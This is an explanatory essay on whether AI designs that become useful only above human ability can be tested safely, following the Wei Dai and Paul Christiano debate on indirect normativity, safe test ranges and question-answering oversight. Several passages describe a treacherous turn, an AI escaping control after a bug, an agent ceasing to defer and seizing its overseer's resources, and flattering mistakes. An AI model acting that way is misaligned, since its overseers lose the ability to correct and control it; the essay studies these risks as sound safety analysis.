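# Testing AI designs that are useful only once they exceed human ability

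## The testing problem and the designs it arises for

Engineers usually test a new machine at low power, where a failure does little harm, and raise the power as good results come in. Some proposed designs for advanced artificial intelligence are hard to test this way because they would produce nothing of value until the system was more capable than the people testing it. The clearest examples are AIs that must work out what a person would conclude after reflecting for a very long time, and then act on that conclusion. Only a strong system could perhaps make this prediction, and it might also be able to do irreversible damage if its builders have made a mistake.

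Wei Dai and Paul Christiano discussed the question in 2013. Dai, a computer engineer and cryptographer who writes on AI and decision theory, argued that one family of designs cannot be tested safely. Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), answered that testing can begin with systems at or below human ability. Their disagreement grew out of Dai's earlier claim that a very powerful AI will need answers to philosophical questions that people have not settled.

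### Why a powerful AI would need philosophy

Wei Dai's *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013) considers an AI that would take charge of the resources within humanity's reach, across space and for as long as the universe lasts, and use them as well as possible. Dai describes its purpose as minimising "astronomical waste", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the value lost while the universe's resources lie unused. He distinguishes this from what he calls AI safety, the narrower job of making sure that a particular AI causes no disaster.

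An AI with the larger job has to know which arrangements of matter are worth bringing about, a question for moral philosophy. Moral philosophy depends on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics. For example, whether an AI should run billions of simulated people depends on whether they would have experiences, which nobody has settled. Dai added decision theory (the study of rational choice), epistemology and the philosophy of mathematics, because an AI that got these wrong could go on making bad decisions forever. In his view, the list then covers all the major areas of philosophy.

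Some readers of the post objected to its goal. One leaned towards negative utilitarianism, the view that what matters is reducing suffering, and took "astronomical waste" to imply a commitment to a rival theory. Dai replied that an AI meant to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale would need the same philosophical answers. Another reader would have been content with an AI that improved life on Earth and left people to decide about the rest of the universe later. But people could then do terrible things out there, such as running simulations full of torment, and an AI charged with preventing that would still have to judge what counts as terrible. The exchange narrows Dai's claim without defeating it. An AI with lasting authority over what people may do probably needs something close to a theory of consciousness, though one that translates documents does not. Dai returned to the theme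 six years later in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019).

Dai saw three ways for the builders to deal with the open questions, and accepted that a real design might mix them. One is to build a *normative AI*, which runs on the builders' own finished answers. This is hard, because philosophers have worked on some of these questions for centuries without settling them. The builders would also have to foresee every philosophical problem the AI will ever meet. Dai could name a couple in advance, such as how to treat agents that can copy themselves, or what becomes of a goal when the AI's picture of reality changes radically, but he worried about the ones nobody would think to list.

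Alternatively, the builders could make a *black-box metaphilosophical AI* without understanding metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. The AI would rely on human minds, or models of them, to answer philosophical questions as they arise, since people can do philosophy even though nobody can write down how. Dai's general objection was that it is hard to test or debug something one does not understand. His more specific objection concerned how much ability such a system needs before anyone can test it.

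The remaining option is a *white-box metaphilosophical AI*, which runs an explicit algorithm for doing philosophy that its builders understand. Dai thought this might be the most promising of the three because few people had tried to solve metaphilosophy, so there was no strong evidence that it was beyond human ability. But he also saw no progress on it.

One commenter doubted that a white box could exist at all, citing the Repugnant Conclusion. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that some plausible principles imply that a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller, flourishing one. Philosophers rejected this conclusion because it struck them as wrong, not because it broke a rule of inference, and then looked for a consistent way out. If philosophical progress generally works like that, an algorithm for philosophy would need human values from the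 start, and its builders would have to supply them either as finished answers or by consulting human minds. On that view, the black box and the problem of testing it are harder to avoid than it appears from Dai's list.

### A goal defined by someone's long reflection

Christiano had published a fully worked black-box design the year before, in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's name for a general strategy. The EA Forum's entry *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Christiano's version refers to what a person would judge good after idealised reflection. He thought this was the first precise goal that an AI could pursue, with no caveats or restrictions, without obviously terrible consequences, a standard he called "not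 terrible". He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

He announced the essay on the forum LessWrong under the title *Formalizing value extrapolation*, and the discussion there shows how the parts fit together.

The definition begins with a mathematical model, H, of one human brain. The builders record data from a person, such as brain scans, and define H as the result of a search through possible models for one that explains the data. In the later thread *What is paul-boxing?* Christiano described the target of the search as the simplest model consistent with how the person's observed outputs followed from their inputs. The search would take hopelessly long, but nobody has to carry it out because the definition only requires that it have a definite result.

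The modelled person thinks in a setting written T, an idealised computer with no limit on memory or running time. Christiano noted that T could be specified with the textbook definition of a Turing machine with an input tape, or with a formal description of the programming language Python with unlimited memory. The hypothetical person operates this computer. He expected them to start by making a pleasant place to work, and then a community to work with, made up of copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people found inside simulations of worlds like Earth. They could then take as long as they liked to decide what ought to be done. He called this "explicit" extrapolation because it determines what someone would value on reflection by specifying what they would do in a favourable environment.

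If the hypothetical person accidentally started a program that never finished, the whole definition would return nothing. Christiano therefore proposed stopping any run that exceeded some limit, and gave a million years as an example of a run the limit could allow. He could not keep the limit fixed forever, because the person must eventually be able to run computations of any length.

When the reflection ends, the process returns a single number, which the AI aims to make as high as possible. Several readers were puzzled about how the AI's conduct could affect the output of a fixed mathematical process. It can because the people inside the process have unlimited computing power, so they can simulate the AI and its surroundings, find out what it does, and set the number accordingly. Christiano pointed out that they could even watch the AI reasoning about them as they decided on its reward.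 An AI that understood this would know that it could get a high number by behaving well. The people inside could use the number to steer the AI in detail, for example by rewarding it for replacing itself with a better kind of agent.

Christiano later put the core of the idea more simply, in a post that the site Arbital carries as *Indirect decision theory*. Let w stand for a possible world, meaning a complete way things could turn out, and let a stand for an action open to the AI. Then:

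U(w) = how good the person would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

The AI picks the action a for which E[U(w) | do(a)] is largest.

The letter E stands for the expected value, an average over everything the AI is unsure of, weighted by probability. The expression "do(a)" means "supposing the AI takes action a". Christiano also gave a variant in which the person judges actions directly:

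U′(a) = how good the person would judge action a to be, after an idealised process of reflection

In this variant, the AI picks the action with the largest E[U′(a)]. Philosophers dispute how "supposing the AI takes action a" should work and which probabilities an agent should start from. With U′, the builders can also leave these two questions to the reflecting person, who must then be able to trace the consequences of actions. Christiano considered this a modest requirement, because the reflection only has to be as wise as the AI. A consequence that the AI cannot anticipate cannot influence its choice.

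Christiano wrote that such an AI, if unsure of the verdict, would behave sensibly in light of its uncertainty. An example with invented figures, on a scale from 0 to 1, shows how. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the reflecting person would score some large, irreversible project at 0.8, and a 10% chance that they would score it at 0. The project's expected score is 0.72. If the AI consults people first, the delay lowers the good outcome to 0.79, but in the bad case the AI finds out in time and drops the project, for a score of 0.5. Consulting has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.79 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.76, so the AI consults. The example assumes that the AI's probabilities are reasonably accurate.

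### Easy to define, impossible to compute

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay on this kind of proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2 raised to the power 2^100. The definition fits on one line and specifies exactly one number, but no computer will ever count that many primes. U is out of reach in the same way, since it refers to an unbounded search for a brain model and then an unbounded computation by the modelled person. The comparison also shows how a quantity that can't be computed can still be useful. A theorem estimates the number of primes below any large number very closely, without counting, though someone who doesn't know the theorem can do nothing with the definition alone.

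Christiano hoped that an AI could reason about U as a mathematician reasons about the primes. People cannot run the process either, but they can say some things about its result. For instance, they are fairly sure that the result would count against torturing humans. An AI that can do any reasoning people can do would reach the same conclusion.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion challenged that step by modifying the definition. The modified version replaces the brain scans with a cryptographic hash of them, a short string of digits from which no one can practically recover the original, and adds an instruction to recover the scans by brute force before going on. Mathematically, it still picks out the same person. People who know where the string came from can still say that torture is probably bad according to U, but an AI that has only the formal definition and no way to break the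 hash could never reach that conclusion. Human confidence about U therefore depends on knowing what the symbols refer to, and an AI might lack that knowledge.

Christiano's fallback answer was that the AI could notice that humans are good at predicting one another, and borrow their models of each other or simply ask. The critic replied that the AI would need a usable model of a human before it could borrow anything. It was also unclear what the AI would ask, or how anyone could answer in its terms, given that nobody can formalise "torture". Even with the original definition, which gave the scans in plain form, it seemed implausible to the critic that the AI would succeed with the computing power it might start with, though the critic did not claim to have a strong argument for this. The critic put that computing power within a couple of orders of magnitude of what whole brain emulation (running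 a detailed copy of a particular brain as software) would take. The hash argument succeeds against an AI that reasons from the definition alone. It has less force against one that also studies the world and learns where the string of digits came from, but Christiano himself had called the step from observing the world to drawing mathematical conclusions the sketchy part.

If a system on the wrong side of this gap cannot connect its actions with the verdict at all, its estimate of E[U(w) | do(a)] is the same for every action, so looking for the largest value gives it no basis for choosing between them. One participant worried mainly about whether the AI, on realistic hardware, "would manage to do anything at all".

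In an intermediate state, a system may understand almost nothing about U but still work out that more computing power and more control over its surroundings would help it score well whatever U turns out to be. Some participants worried that such an AI might consume the world's resources to evaluate its own goal. Others expected that an AI clever enough to take over would also realize that it should do so without destroying anything.

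Most software can be tested against a standard that exists outside the program. A chess engine wins or loses, and someone who reads both languages can check a translator's output. The standard for Christiano's AI is the verdict at the end of an idealised reflection that never takes place, so the AI has to estimate that verdict itself and choose its actions by the estimate. A design of this kind is *self-evaluating*. The overseer, meaning the person or process whose judgement the AI is supposed to satisfy, can look at an answer today and find it wise or foolish, but the design exists because its builders do not trust today's judgement to settle such questions. When the AI and the overseer disagree, the AI may have predicted the considered verdict badly, or it may have predicted it well and the overseer has not yet reached it.

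The AI could also predict the verdict perfectly and still do harm, if the verdict is bad. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the brain model, but the capacity to go hungry is also part of what lets people sympathise with others. Whether the model includes hunger may change what the modelled person concludes after centuries of thought. On LessWrong, participants raised the possibility that the person's values would drift over such a span, or that the simulated people would turn out to be selfish and direct the AI to serve them instead of the biological humans outside. A test of the whole design would have to catch faults like these as well as errors of prediction.

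### Three levels of ability

Whether anyone can test such a design safely depends on the order in which certain abilities emerge. The framework below is this reference's own, and neither Dai nor Christiano used its terms. For now, it treats ability as a single scale with three points marked on it.

- The *informative level* is the lowest ability at which some test is informative, meaning that a sound design and a faulty one would pass it with clearly different probabilities.
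- The *harm level* is the lowest ability at which a faulty system could do irreversible harm, for instance by getting permanently out of its builders' control.
- The *useful level* is the lowest ability at which the system's output is worth having.

The *safe test range* runs from the informative level up to the harm level, and it exists only if the informative level is lower. Suppose a capable human is at 100 on the ability scale, tests become informative at 60, and a faulty system becomes dangerous at 90. Builders can then test safely between 60 and 90, even if the system produces nothing of value below 150. If tests instead become informative only at 120, builders have no safe range.

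That condition does not depend on the useful level. A design that is useful only above human ability may still have informative tests that don't require superhuman ability. The useful and informative levels are easy to confuse because people find out whether most products work by using them. Suppose an AI is meant eventually to predict the result of a thousand years of reflection. Its builders might ask it to predict what someone will think about an unfamiliar moral question after an afternoon of reflection, and then give the person the afternoon. The prediction has no value in itself, since the person was about to supply the answer anyway, but comparing the two could still expose a fault. It is fair to doubt whether any system weak enough to be safe could attempt this test, and whether success over an afternoon reveals much about a millennium. Both doubts concern where the informative level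 lies, and anyone who claims it lies above the harm level has to argue for that separately.

When the useful level lies above the harm level, as in the example with 150 and 90, testing inside the safe range cannot reach the ability at which the builders mean to run the system. At some point they must go past 90 based on what they saw below it. A safe test range is therefore necessary for cautious development of such a design, but it may not be enough, because the evidence gathered inside the range also has to hold outside it.

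A single scale hides how uneven real abilities are. A system might write software better than any programmer and still model a particular person's moral judgement badly. The harm level depends on skills like breaking into computers, deceiving people and making long plans, and on what the builders have connected the system to. Informative tests of a self-evaluating design depend mostly on how well the system models its overseer and follows philosophical argument. If builders could develop these skills while holding back the dangerous ones, they would have a wide safe range. If the dangerous skills come first, the range could vanish while the system is still poor at philosophy. The three levels are better pictured as boundaries in a space of many abilities, which different ways of building an AI could cross in different orders.

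### What a passed test is worth

How much builders learn from a passed test depends on how often a faulty design would also pass it. A faulty design is one that would go wrong at the level of ability its builders intend to use, regardless of how it behaves while weak. Suppose half of all candidate designs are faulty, and a sound design passes a certain test 95% of the time.

Suppose builders test 200 designs, 100 sound and 100 faulty, and 95 of the sound ones pass. If 10% of the faulty designs also pass, 10 of the 105 passing designs are faulty. A pass therefore lowers the chance of a fault from 50% to about 10%. If 90% of the faulty designs pass, 90 of the 185 passing designs are faulty, or about 49%, so the builders have learned almost nothing. If 95% pass, the test cannot distinguish faulty designs from sound ones, because both pass at the same rate.

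| How often a faulty design passes | Chance of a fault after a pass | Chance of a fault after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 10% | about 95% |
| 90% | about 49% | about 67% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |

Under these starting assumptions, a design that passes has a probability of f / (f + 0.95) of being faulty, where f is the probability that a faulty design passes.

Repeating a weak test helps less than one might expect. If faulty designs pass 90% of the time and sound ones 95%, it would take 41 passes in a row to bring the chance of a fault just under 10%, and a sound design would manage that only about 12% of the time. Builders could instead count passes and failures over many hundreds of runs, which would eventually distinguish the two pass rates. But that calculation assumes the runs are independent, and runs of one system on similar questions are not, because a test that misses a fault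 once will tend to miss it again for the same reason.

Sound and faulty designs can have similar pass rates for different reasons. If the system is too weak to model its overseer, both kinds of design produce poor answers and nearly all fail. Once the system is stronger, nearly all may pass, either because the fault has no effect until ability rises further or because a faulty system behaves well for as long as it gains by doing so, which writers on AI call a treacherous turn. Builders have a safe test range only if the two rates clearly differ at some ability level between these two conditions and below the harm level.

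## The case that no safe test exists

Wei Dai argued that black-box metaphilosophical designs have no safe test range. He made the point briefly in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* and at more length in the comments, where he and Christiano were apparently still arguing in about 2015. The argument was part of a wider pessimism. Dai doubted that humans could solve the problems of building an AI fit to manage the universe's resources, partly because the problems are hard and partly because builders would have little opportunity for trial and error.

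### The argument in steps

By the time of the longer exchange, Christiano was defending two designs besides the mathematical definition of 2012. One was a system that answers questions. The other was a reinforcement learner, a system that learns from rewards, and its rewards depended on how the overseer scored its actions. Dai's argument against both has four steps.

1. The system has to predict how the overseer would judge its answers on reflection. For a philosophical question, that means predicting the results of the overseer's philosophical thinking.
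2. A person in the system's place could ask "What would I think of this answer?" and rely on the overseer having a similar mind. An AI with no philosophical ability of its own can't do this. It would have to build a detailed model of the overseer from scratch, including the overseer's ability to do philosophy, and Dai considered that a superhuman feat.
3. A system too weak to build the model gives poor answers, which provide no insight into how safe it will be later.
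4. A system with enough computing power to build the model also has enough to do great harm. If its design or its code contains a bug, it may rapidly improve itself and escape control when the builders switch it on to test it.

In the terms introduced earlier, Dai placed the informative level at or above the harm level. Dai's last step is only that a bug *may* lead to an escape, and a flawless system would presumably cause no trouble. But the builders would want a test precisely because they don't know whether their system is flawless.

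The argument is most persuasive when the AI has to obtain a working copy of a human mind before it can answer anything. One commenter proposed writing a team of simulated philosophers into the AI's goal and leaving the hard questions to them. Dai replied that the AI would first need superhuman power just to acquire the computers to run the simulation, so nobody could safely check beforehand that the simulated team would give sane answers. He understood Christiano's original design in a similar way, with the AI developing brain emulation itself. An AI that did this would have to carry out difficult research and gather a great deal of hardware before it produced its first philosophical answer. The dangerous abilities would come first because the AI would need them to get the philosophical ones. (The commenter had meant that people would develop emulation and could test it separately, which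 avoids this problem.)

Dai also limited the argument in two ways. He said it applied to Christiano's proposals and not to AI in general, after someone pointed out that Google Maps gives better directions than a person without modelling anybody. The second limit matters more today. Christiano described a broad class of AIs that have a concept of "what I would want", possibly because their concepts happen to resemble human ones. Dai replied that his claim about testing did not cover these AIs. He expected them to fail for a different reason. He argued that human concepts are fuzzy and depend on how human minds work, so an AI with an alien way of thinking would probably not share them closely enough.

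### Disaster before competence

*Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* contains a second, separate complaint. Even if the builders make no mistakes, nothing explains why the AI would avoid causing a disaster before it becomes philosophically competent. During that time it is powerful and acting on the world, but it has not yet worked out what is valuable.

The commenter who proposed the simulated philosophers suggested that the goal should refer to the state of the Earth at a recent date. The AI would then have a reason to record that state before it understood its goal, since otherwise it would probably use the Earth for something else. Even an AI without bugs could therefore use up the world to evaluate its own goal, as some readers of Christiano's essay had feared.

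The two complaints need different remedies. An AI that did nothing until it understood its goal would be harmless until then, but its builders might still have no way to test what it would do afterwards. Another commenter suggested giving the AI fixed values, reliable enough to prevent an early disaster, and letting its own philosophy take over later. If those values worked, they would answer the second complaint, but the builders would still not know whether the philosophy that took over was sound.

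### The alien overseer

Christiano asked Dai to imagine himself in the AI's position, working for a superintelligent alien with very different values and philosophical views. Christiano expected that Dai could serve the alien's values nearly as well as his own. If so, an AI weaker than its overseer could do useful work without a perfect model of the overseer's mind.

Dai agreed about the early stage. While he was no more intelligent than the alien, he would probably do nothing the alien would find terrible, gather resources, and keep the alien safe and in control of them. He worried about what would happen if the alien came to trust him and raised his abilities above its own. His model of the alien would become more precise until he judged it as good as the alien itself. He might then decide that he could serve the alien better by using the resources directly instead of leaving it in control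 of them. If the model was subtly wrong, the result could be disastrous for the alien. Dai added that a more capable agent might also exploit a flaw in the arrangement's design to subvert it.

An agent can become more accurate and more dangerous at the same time. Suppose that asking the alien about a decision uses up 1% of the decision's value, that the alien always answers correctly, and that acting on a wrong guess loses everything. The agent should then ask whenever it thinks its chance of error is above 1%. While it is weak, it would guess wrongly 20% of the time and believes the figure is 15%, so it asks, and its errors do no harm. Later it would guess wrongly only 3% of the time but believes the figure is 0.5%, so it stops asking. Over twenty independent decisions, it then has about a 46% chance of at least one disaster. The earlier example of an AI that sensibly consults people assumed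 that the AI's probabilities were reasonably accurate, but in Dai's story they are not.

Christiano thought that a smarter agent should make fewer mistakes of this kind, and that slightly weaker versions of it could probably spot the flaw in time. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives a reason to doubt that earlier good conduct would carry over. He expects a superintelligent AI to have options that people could not have imagined and that human concepts fit awkwardly at best. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so he supposes that ants had been able to align humans with their interests, and writes a series of fictional memoirs by those humans. None of the ways of aligning humans that he tries seems completely satisfactory from the ants' point of view. Two models of an overseer's values could agree on every choice the overseer has ever faced but differ on choices that only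 a stronger agent has.

The alien story changes Dai's argument considerably. In the four steps, testing a weak system is uninformative because sound and faulty designs both give poor answers, whereas in the alien story it is because both behave well. The agent sincerely defers while it knows that its model is poor, and sincerely stops when it wrongly believes that the model is good enough. In a treacherous turn, it would only be pretending to defer. Dai's argument can therefore hold even if weak systems are useful, as long as their good behaviour comes from deferring and they later stop.

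### Why asking the overseer tests so little

Christiano suggested that even a fairly weak AI could work out that "gather resources and leave the user in control" is a strategy that earns praise, and follow it. Dai objected that gathering resources repeatedly raises ethical questions. Selling a new technology may make human extinction more likely, trade can enrich one group at another's expense, and mining raises questions about how much to leave for later generations. The AI also needs some view on how much animal suffering matters. It could ask the overseer, but Dai doubted that the overseer could answer all these questions or should be confident in any answer.

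While the overseer answers the AI's philosophical questions, the AI's own philosophical ability has little effect on what it does. If the overseer decides how much moral weight animals should get, an AI with excellent judgement and an AI with terrible judgement both carry out the same decision. The builders learn whether the AI passes on questions honestly and follows the replies, but not what it would conclude alone, even though the design is ultimately meant to have it reach its own conclusions. Dai wrote that he could not see how to test whether a black-box AI does philosophy correctly on its own without giving it enough power to escape human control if something went wrong.

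The phase is somewhat more informative than this suggests, because the AI has to notice which questions are ethical. In one of Dai's examples, an AI could build many smaller agents that learn from negative feedback, and whether that feedback is bad for the agents is an open moral question. An AI that builds them without raising the question reveals a philosophical blind spot, provided the overseer notices the omission. The builders could also have the AI record a prediction of each overseer reply before receiving it. An AI that expects to be wrong 15% of the time but is wrong 20% of the time would then reveal its overconfidence while it was still asking questions. Such a record is good evidence of how well the AI predicts the overseer's replies today, but weaker evidence of how well it predicts the overseer's considered verdict, since today's replies may be mistaken.

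Dai also expected people to cut the phase short. Waiting for a human answer before each doubtful step slows an AI down, especially when its overseer has complicated or uncertain moral views. In a competitive world, the least scrupulous owners would be the first to let their AIs act alone.

### Does the model have to be built from scratch?

The second step, as Dai originally stated it, is less plausible now. Dai pictured an AI that begins with no philosophical ability and has to reconstruct a human mind from observations of a particular person. Developers now start by training large language models to predict a vast amount of human writing, including philosophical arguments and people's reactions to them. A model trained this way has a lot of information about how people judge arguments before anyone asks it about a particular overseer.

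The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) notes in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that most human knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it in their judgements but cannot state it. If a model predicts those judgements accurately, its weights (the numbers adjusted in training) effectively contain that knowledge. Prediction is therefore a way to capture some of the philosophical skill that nobody can write down.

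There is some evidence that this has happened. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for the research group Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' philosophical answers above those of most undergraduates and somewhat below those of doctoral students. This is one reader's impression, not a measurement, but even a much lower rating would count against the claim that systems without superhuman modelling ability have nothing helpful to offer on philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog also expects models trained on human data to pick up many human intuitions, and observes that today's models agree that pointless intense pain is bad.

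Dai can still defend a narrower version of the claim. Human writing records what people concluded after an afternoon, a career, or at most a few thousand years of philosophical tradition, not after a million years of thought with unlimited computing power. Predicting what someone would conclude after that much thought may still require superhuman ability, even if a model can predict tomorrow's opinion fairly well. Cunningham listed several ways a model that learns from human judgements could outperform people, but in 2023 he found little evidence that any had done so.

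Dai's wording also allowed for an AI that has native philosophical ability and so doesn't need to build a separate model of the overseer. Training has arguably given language models some of this ability. Their concepts may also resemble human ones, and Dai exempted such AIs from his claim about testing. But their builders face a problem he raised in the same thread. If people teach an AI to do philosophy without understanding philosophy themselves, they can't easily tell whether it has learned the real thing or a subtly wrong version. Bentham's Bulldog, who is more hopeful than Dai, describes one way this could happen. Careful reasoning might only make a set of beliefs more consistent, so an AI with bad starting points could reason very well and still be wrong.

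So the first three steps do not show that a language model must be superhuman before anyone can learn from testing its philosophy. The alien story is a better argument against such a system, because the agent in it understands its overseer quite well from the beginning.

### Can poor answers still be informative?

Dai's claim that a weak system's answers would give "no insights" into its eventual safety is too strong for some faults. Suppose a programming error makes the system seek the approval of whoever spoke last instead of the overseer's. The error would appear in its answers to simple questions about dinner plans, long before it could say anything sensible about ethics. In general, a weak system can reveal a fault in any part of the design that it already uses.

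Poor answers may also differ in informative ways. Suppose two systems each predict an overseer's moral judgements correctly 60% of the time. The first makes scattered mistakes, which become rarer as it sees more of the overseer's past decisions. Nearly all of the second system's mistakes flatter the overseer, and more examples don't make them rarer. Nobody would use either system for advice, but the pattern in the second system's mistakes gives its builders a specific reason to worry.

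Dai's argument is stronger for faults that affect only reasoning the weak system never attempts. For example, an AI might handle short arguments well and go wrong only when it builds on hundreds of its own earlier conclusions. Weak versions that never get beyond a few steps would not reveal this. The "no insight" claim is therefore plausible for some philosophical faults but wrong for many ordinary bugs. However, the fourth step depends on a bug, and finding ordinary bugs at low power leaves fewer that could cause an escape at high power.

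### Distrust of theoretical safety arguments

Christiano conceded that the question-answering design was hard to test, but defended the reinforcement learner. He thought the fear of catastrophe rested on a treacherous turn or something similar, and asked whether Dai had any other reason to expect a catastrophe. Dai replied that he had no specific reason in mind, but expected that, in general, failures involving large amounts of computing power could easily be catastrophic. Christiano had offered theoretical arguments that they would not be, but Dai was sceptical of such arguments.

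This admission matters because builders can't design a test for a failure that nobody has described. Christiano also asked why the general worry should count more against black-box designs than against any other AI. General distrust is still some evidence, because engineers who build something new and complicated often meet failures that nobody predicted. They usually deal with these failures by trying again, but Dai argued that a failure at superhuman ability might not allow another attempt. His argument supports great caution about raising a system's power, but it doesn't establish the original claim that every test at lower power is uninformative.

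Dai was equally wary of judging an approach by its reputation. In an EA Forum discussion, someone had rated research on AIs that learn to reason from humans as more promising than the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its mathematical research on AI alignment. Dai worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because it was less mature and fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion, and noted that some people had examined it without publishing their criticisms.

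Dai said that in practice he would be very reluctant to give superhuman abilities to any black-box design he had seen, even if the theory looked good and the builders had fixed every problem found at lower power. Basically the only reason he could think of to do so was time pressure, for instance from a race to build AI.

### How Dai has restated the problem

*The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) states the concern without relying on any one design. A good long-term future seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard, so the future could go badly even if an AI obeyed its users perfectly. By then Dai had added two possible solutions to the three from 2013. People might agree to stop technological progress and reflect for a long time before settling space, or AIs might stay under the control of users, enough of whom cared about getting the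 philosophy right.

In late 2025 Dai began to separate legible safety problems from illegible ones. Company leaders and policymakers can recognise legible problems, so they are unlikely to allow the release of an AI that still has them. An interview with Dai that Forethought published in June 2026 describes illegible problems as crucially important issues that almost nobody has noticed. Dai worries that solving the legible problems can bring the release forward while the illegible ones remain. If tests show that an AI no longer deceives its testers or helps people make weapons, its developers have a good reason to release it. But the AI might still hold a mistaken view about which computer programs can suffer. Even if it stated that view openly during the tests, the developers' reports might not mention it, because nobody knew that it mattered.

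The interview also covered whether the wisdom of leading AIs will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, the dangerous abilities will still arrive before the philosophical ones, as in the 2013 argument, though for a different reason. Such an AI could begin doing philosophy without superhuman power, but it would improve faster at other things.

Dai's recommendations follow from this. In an EA Forum exchange, Dai urged more philosophers to work on problems related to AI safety, mainly by making those problems legible to AI researchers and decision-makers, because working on them directly is very hard. By spring 2026, he was also arguing there for an immediate pause in AI development, partly to give people time to try to solve metaphilosophy or find ways to make AIs better at philosophy. In 2013, he had wanted people to make themselves smarter before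 trying to build such an AI, and had complained that work on AI left less time for this.

The newer position is easier to defend because it doesn't require modelling an overseer to be a superhuman task. It is also a weaker claim about testing. Builders may fail to look for an illegible philosophical fault, but they might still be able to find it safely once someone had told them what to look for.

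## The case that testing can begin at or below human level

Christiano argued that people can learn from a system before it is superhuman. He had described both the question-answering system and the reinforcement learner as using human-level abilities, and he thought they could also work with subhuman ones. If so, builders can test the whole design on a system too weak to escape them, because tests become informative at a lower level of ability than the level at which the system could do harm.

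Christiano offered the alien thought experiment in reply to Dai's point that a human helper can rely on having a mind like the overseer's. A person serving a superintelligent alien couldn't rely on that. Anyone who agrees with Christiano that the person would still serve the alien well therefore needs some other reason to expect a weak AI to serve people badly.

### A strategy within reach of a weak agent

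Christiano expected a weak AI to manage the strategy that Dai agreed he would follow for the alien: avoid anything terrible, gather resources and leave the overseer in control. A reinforcement learner should find this strategy especially easily, since its builders can tell it what they want and reward it for listening.

His post *Challenges for safe AI from RL* treats the strategy as a lower bound on how well an AI would do. He didn't expect an AI to follow exactly these rules, but one that reasons well enough to be effective in the world could find them, so whatever it does instead should earn at least as good a rating. If the overseer judges well, the results should also be at least as good.

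The AI needs only a rough model of people for this. Christiano thought it could probably learn what people find really objectionable by reading what they have written. It would probably be enough for the AI to know that people can somehow tell whether something is true by thinking about it, and to have a very crude idea of their preferences. The danger would come from an AI that was brilliant at gaining influence but understood almost nothing about people. He thought such an AI was unlikely, because reasoning about people is useful and developers want AI that can do it. Language models, which learn from human writing from the start, are very different from such an AI.

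He did not think philosophical questions were special. An AI that is unsure how much animals matter can treat this like any other uncertainty about what its user wants, and leave the decision to the user. He also pointed out that if someone could write a simple algorithm with weak philosophical ability, as Dai hoped to do for a white-box AI, a reinforcement learner could use the same algorithm to earn a reasonable reward.

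Builders can watch a weak system carry out the strategy. For example, they could have an assistant run an online shop for a month on a small budget and see whether it buys fake reviews, leaves the owner in charge of the accounts, and stops when told to. A system that had learned to maximise sales by any means would probably do worse on these tests than a sound one, and neither could do much damage by running a shop.

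Such a test reveals little about how the assistant would settle a philosophical question alone, which was Dai's objection. Christiano's answer, in effect, is that the assistant doesn't have to, because the user stays in control. That answer depends on a stronger version continuing to defer to the user.

### The question-answering design

Christiano defended one of his two designs more strongly than the other. *Safe AI from question-answering* starts with a box that answers yes-or-no questions at least as well as some reference human. To make a decision, the AI asks the box which option the user would think best after considering the situation at great length, and takes the option the box rates more probable. "The user" and "at great length" have formal definitions much like those of 2012.

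He proved that this design makes the best possible use of the box. Suppose that some rival AI, B, would get better results than his AI, A, as judged by the user after deliberation. Let Uᵢ stand for the expected utility if B makes the first i decisions and A makes the rest. For n decisions:

Uₙ − U₀ = (U₁ − U₀) + (U₂ − U₁) + … + (Uₙ − Uₙ₋₁)

The left side is B's total advantage over A. In the simplified version Christiano analysed, each bracket on the right is B's chance of answering that question correctly minus A's. So if B has an overall advantage, it must answer these questions better on average, and the builders could have had a better box.

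If the box is as good as builders can make it, any remaining fault lies in the model of the user or in the environment where the user deliberates. Builders can't test either properly, because nobody can run the deliberation. The hypothetical user's experiences would also be completely unlike everyday life, and Christiano worried that the user might decide they were in a simulation and behave erratically. Builders also have no examples of correct answers to train the box on, so they have to train it on other questions and hope that the skill carries over.

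Christiano therefore conceded that the question-answering system was hard to test, and that it could behave well in early tests and then act against its builders. But he thought any failure would probably be harmless, with the system just not working.

### Asking a real person some of the time

To get around the missing examples, Christiano replaced the endless deliberation with steps that a real person can carry out. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, a person gets a question Q and a few days to answer it. They can also put any other question to an oracle, J, which replies at once. Let R(Q, J) stand for the answer they finally write down. J represents the person's considered judgement if, for every question:

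J(Q) = R(Q, J)

A few more days of thought with J's help would not change any of J's answers. For example, someone working out whether White wins a game of chess could ask J about the position after each possible move, and J's answers would in turn reflect what the person would say about those positions.

Builders would approximate J with a program that predicts what the person would write. In Christiano's example, the program answers 99% of questions by prediction alone. For the other 1%, the person also works through the question properly, and the program learns from the result. In a related arrangement he called *Human in counterfactual loop*, the system consults a human with very small probability and otherwise does what it predicts the human would have told it to do.

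Christiano noticed a flaw in his first version, which picked training questions at random. Nearly all random strings of text are meaningless, so a program could answer 99.999% of them correctly and still get every real question wrong. A person who drew a meaningful question by chance might also suspect something strange was going on and behave differently. Christiano linked this flaw to problems that Dai and another critic, Vladimir Slepnev, had raised about his earlier definition. In the revised version, the program draws its training questions from its own prediction of what people and the system will ask. If it predicts well, builders can test it on the same kind of question it will face in use.

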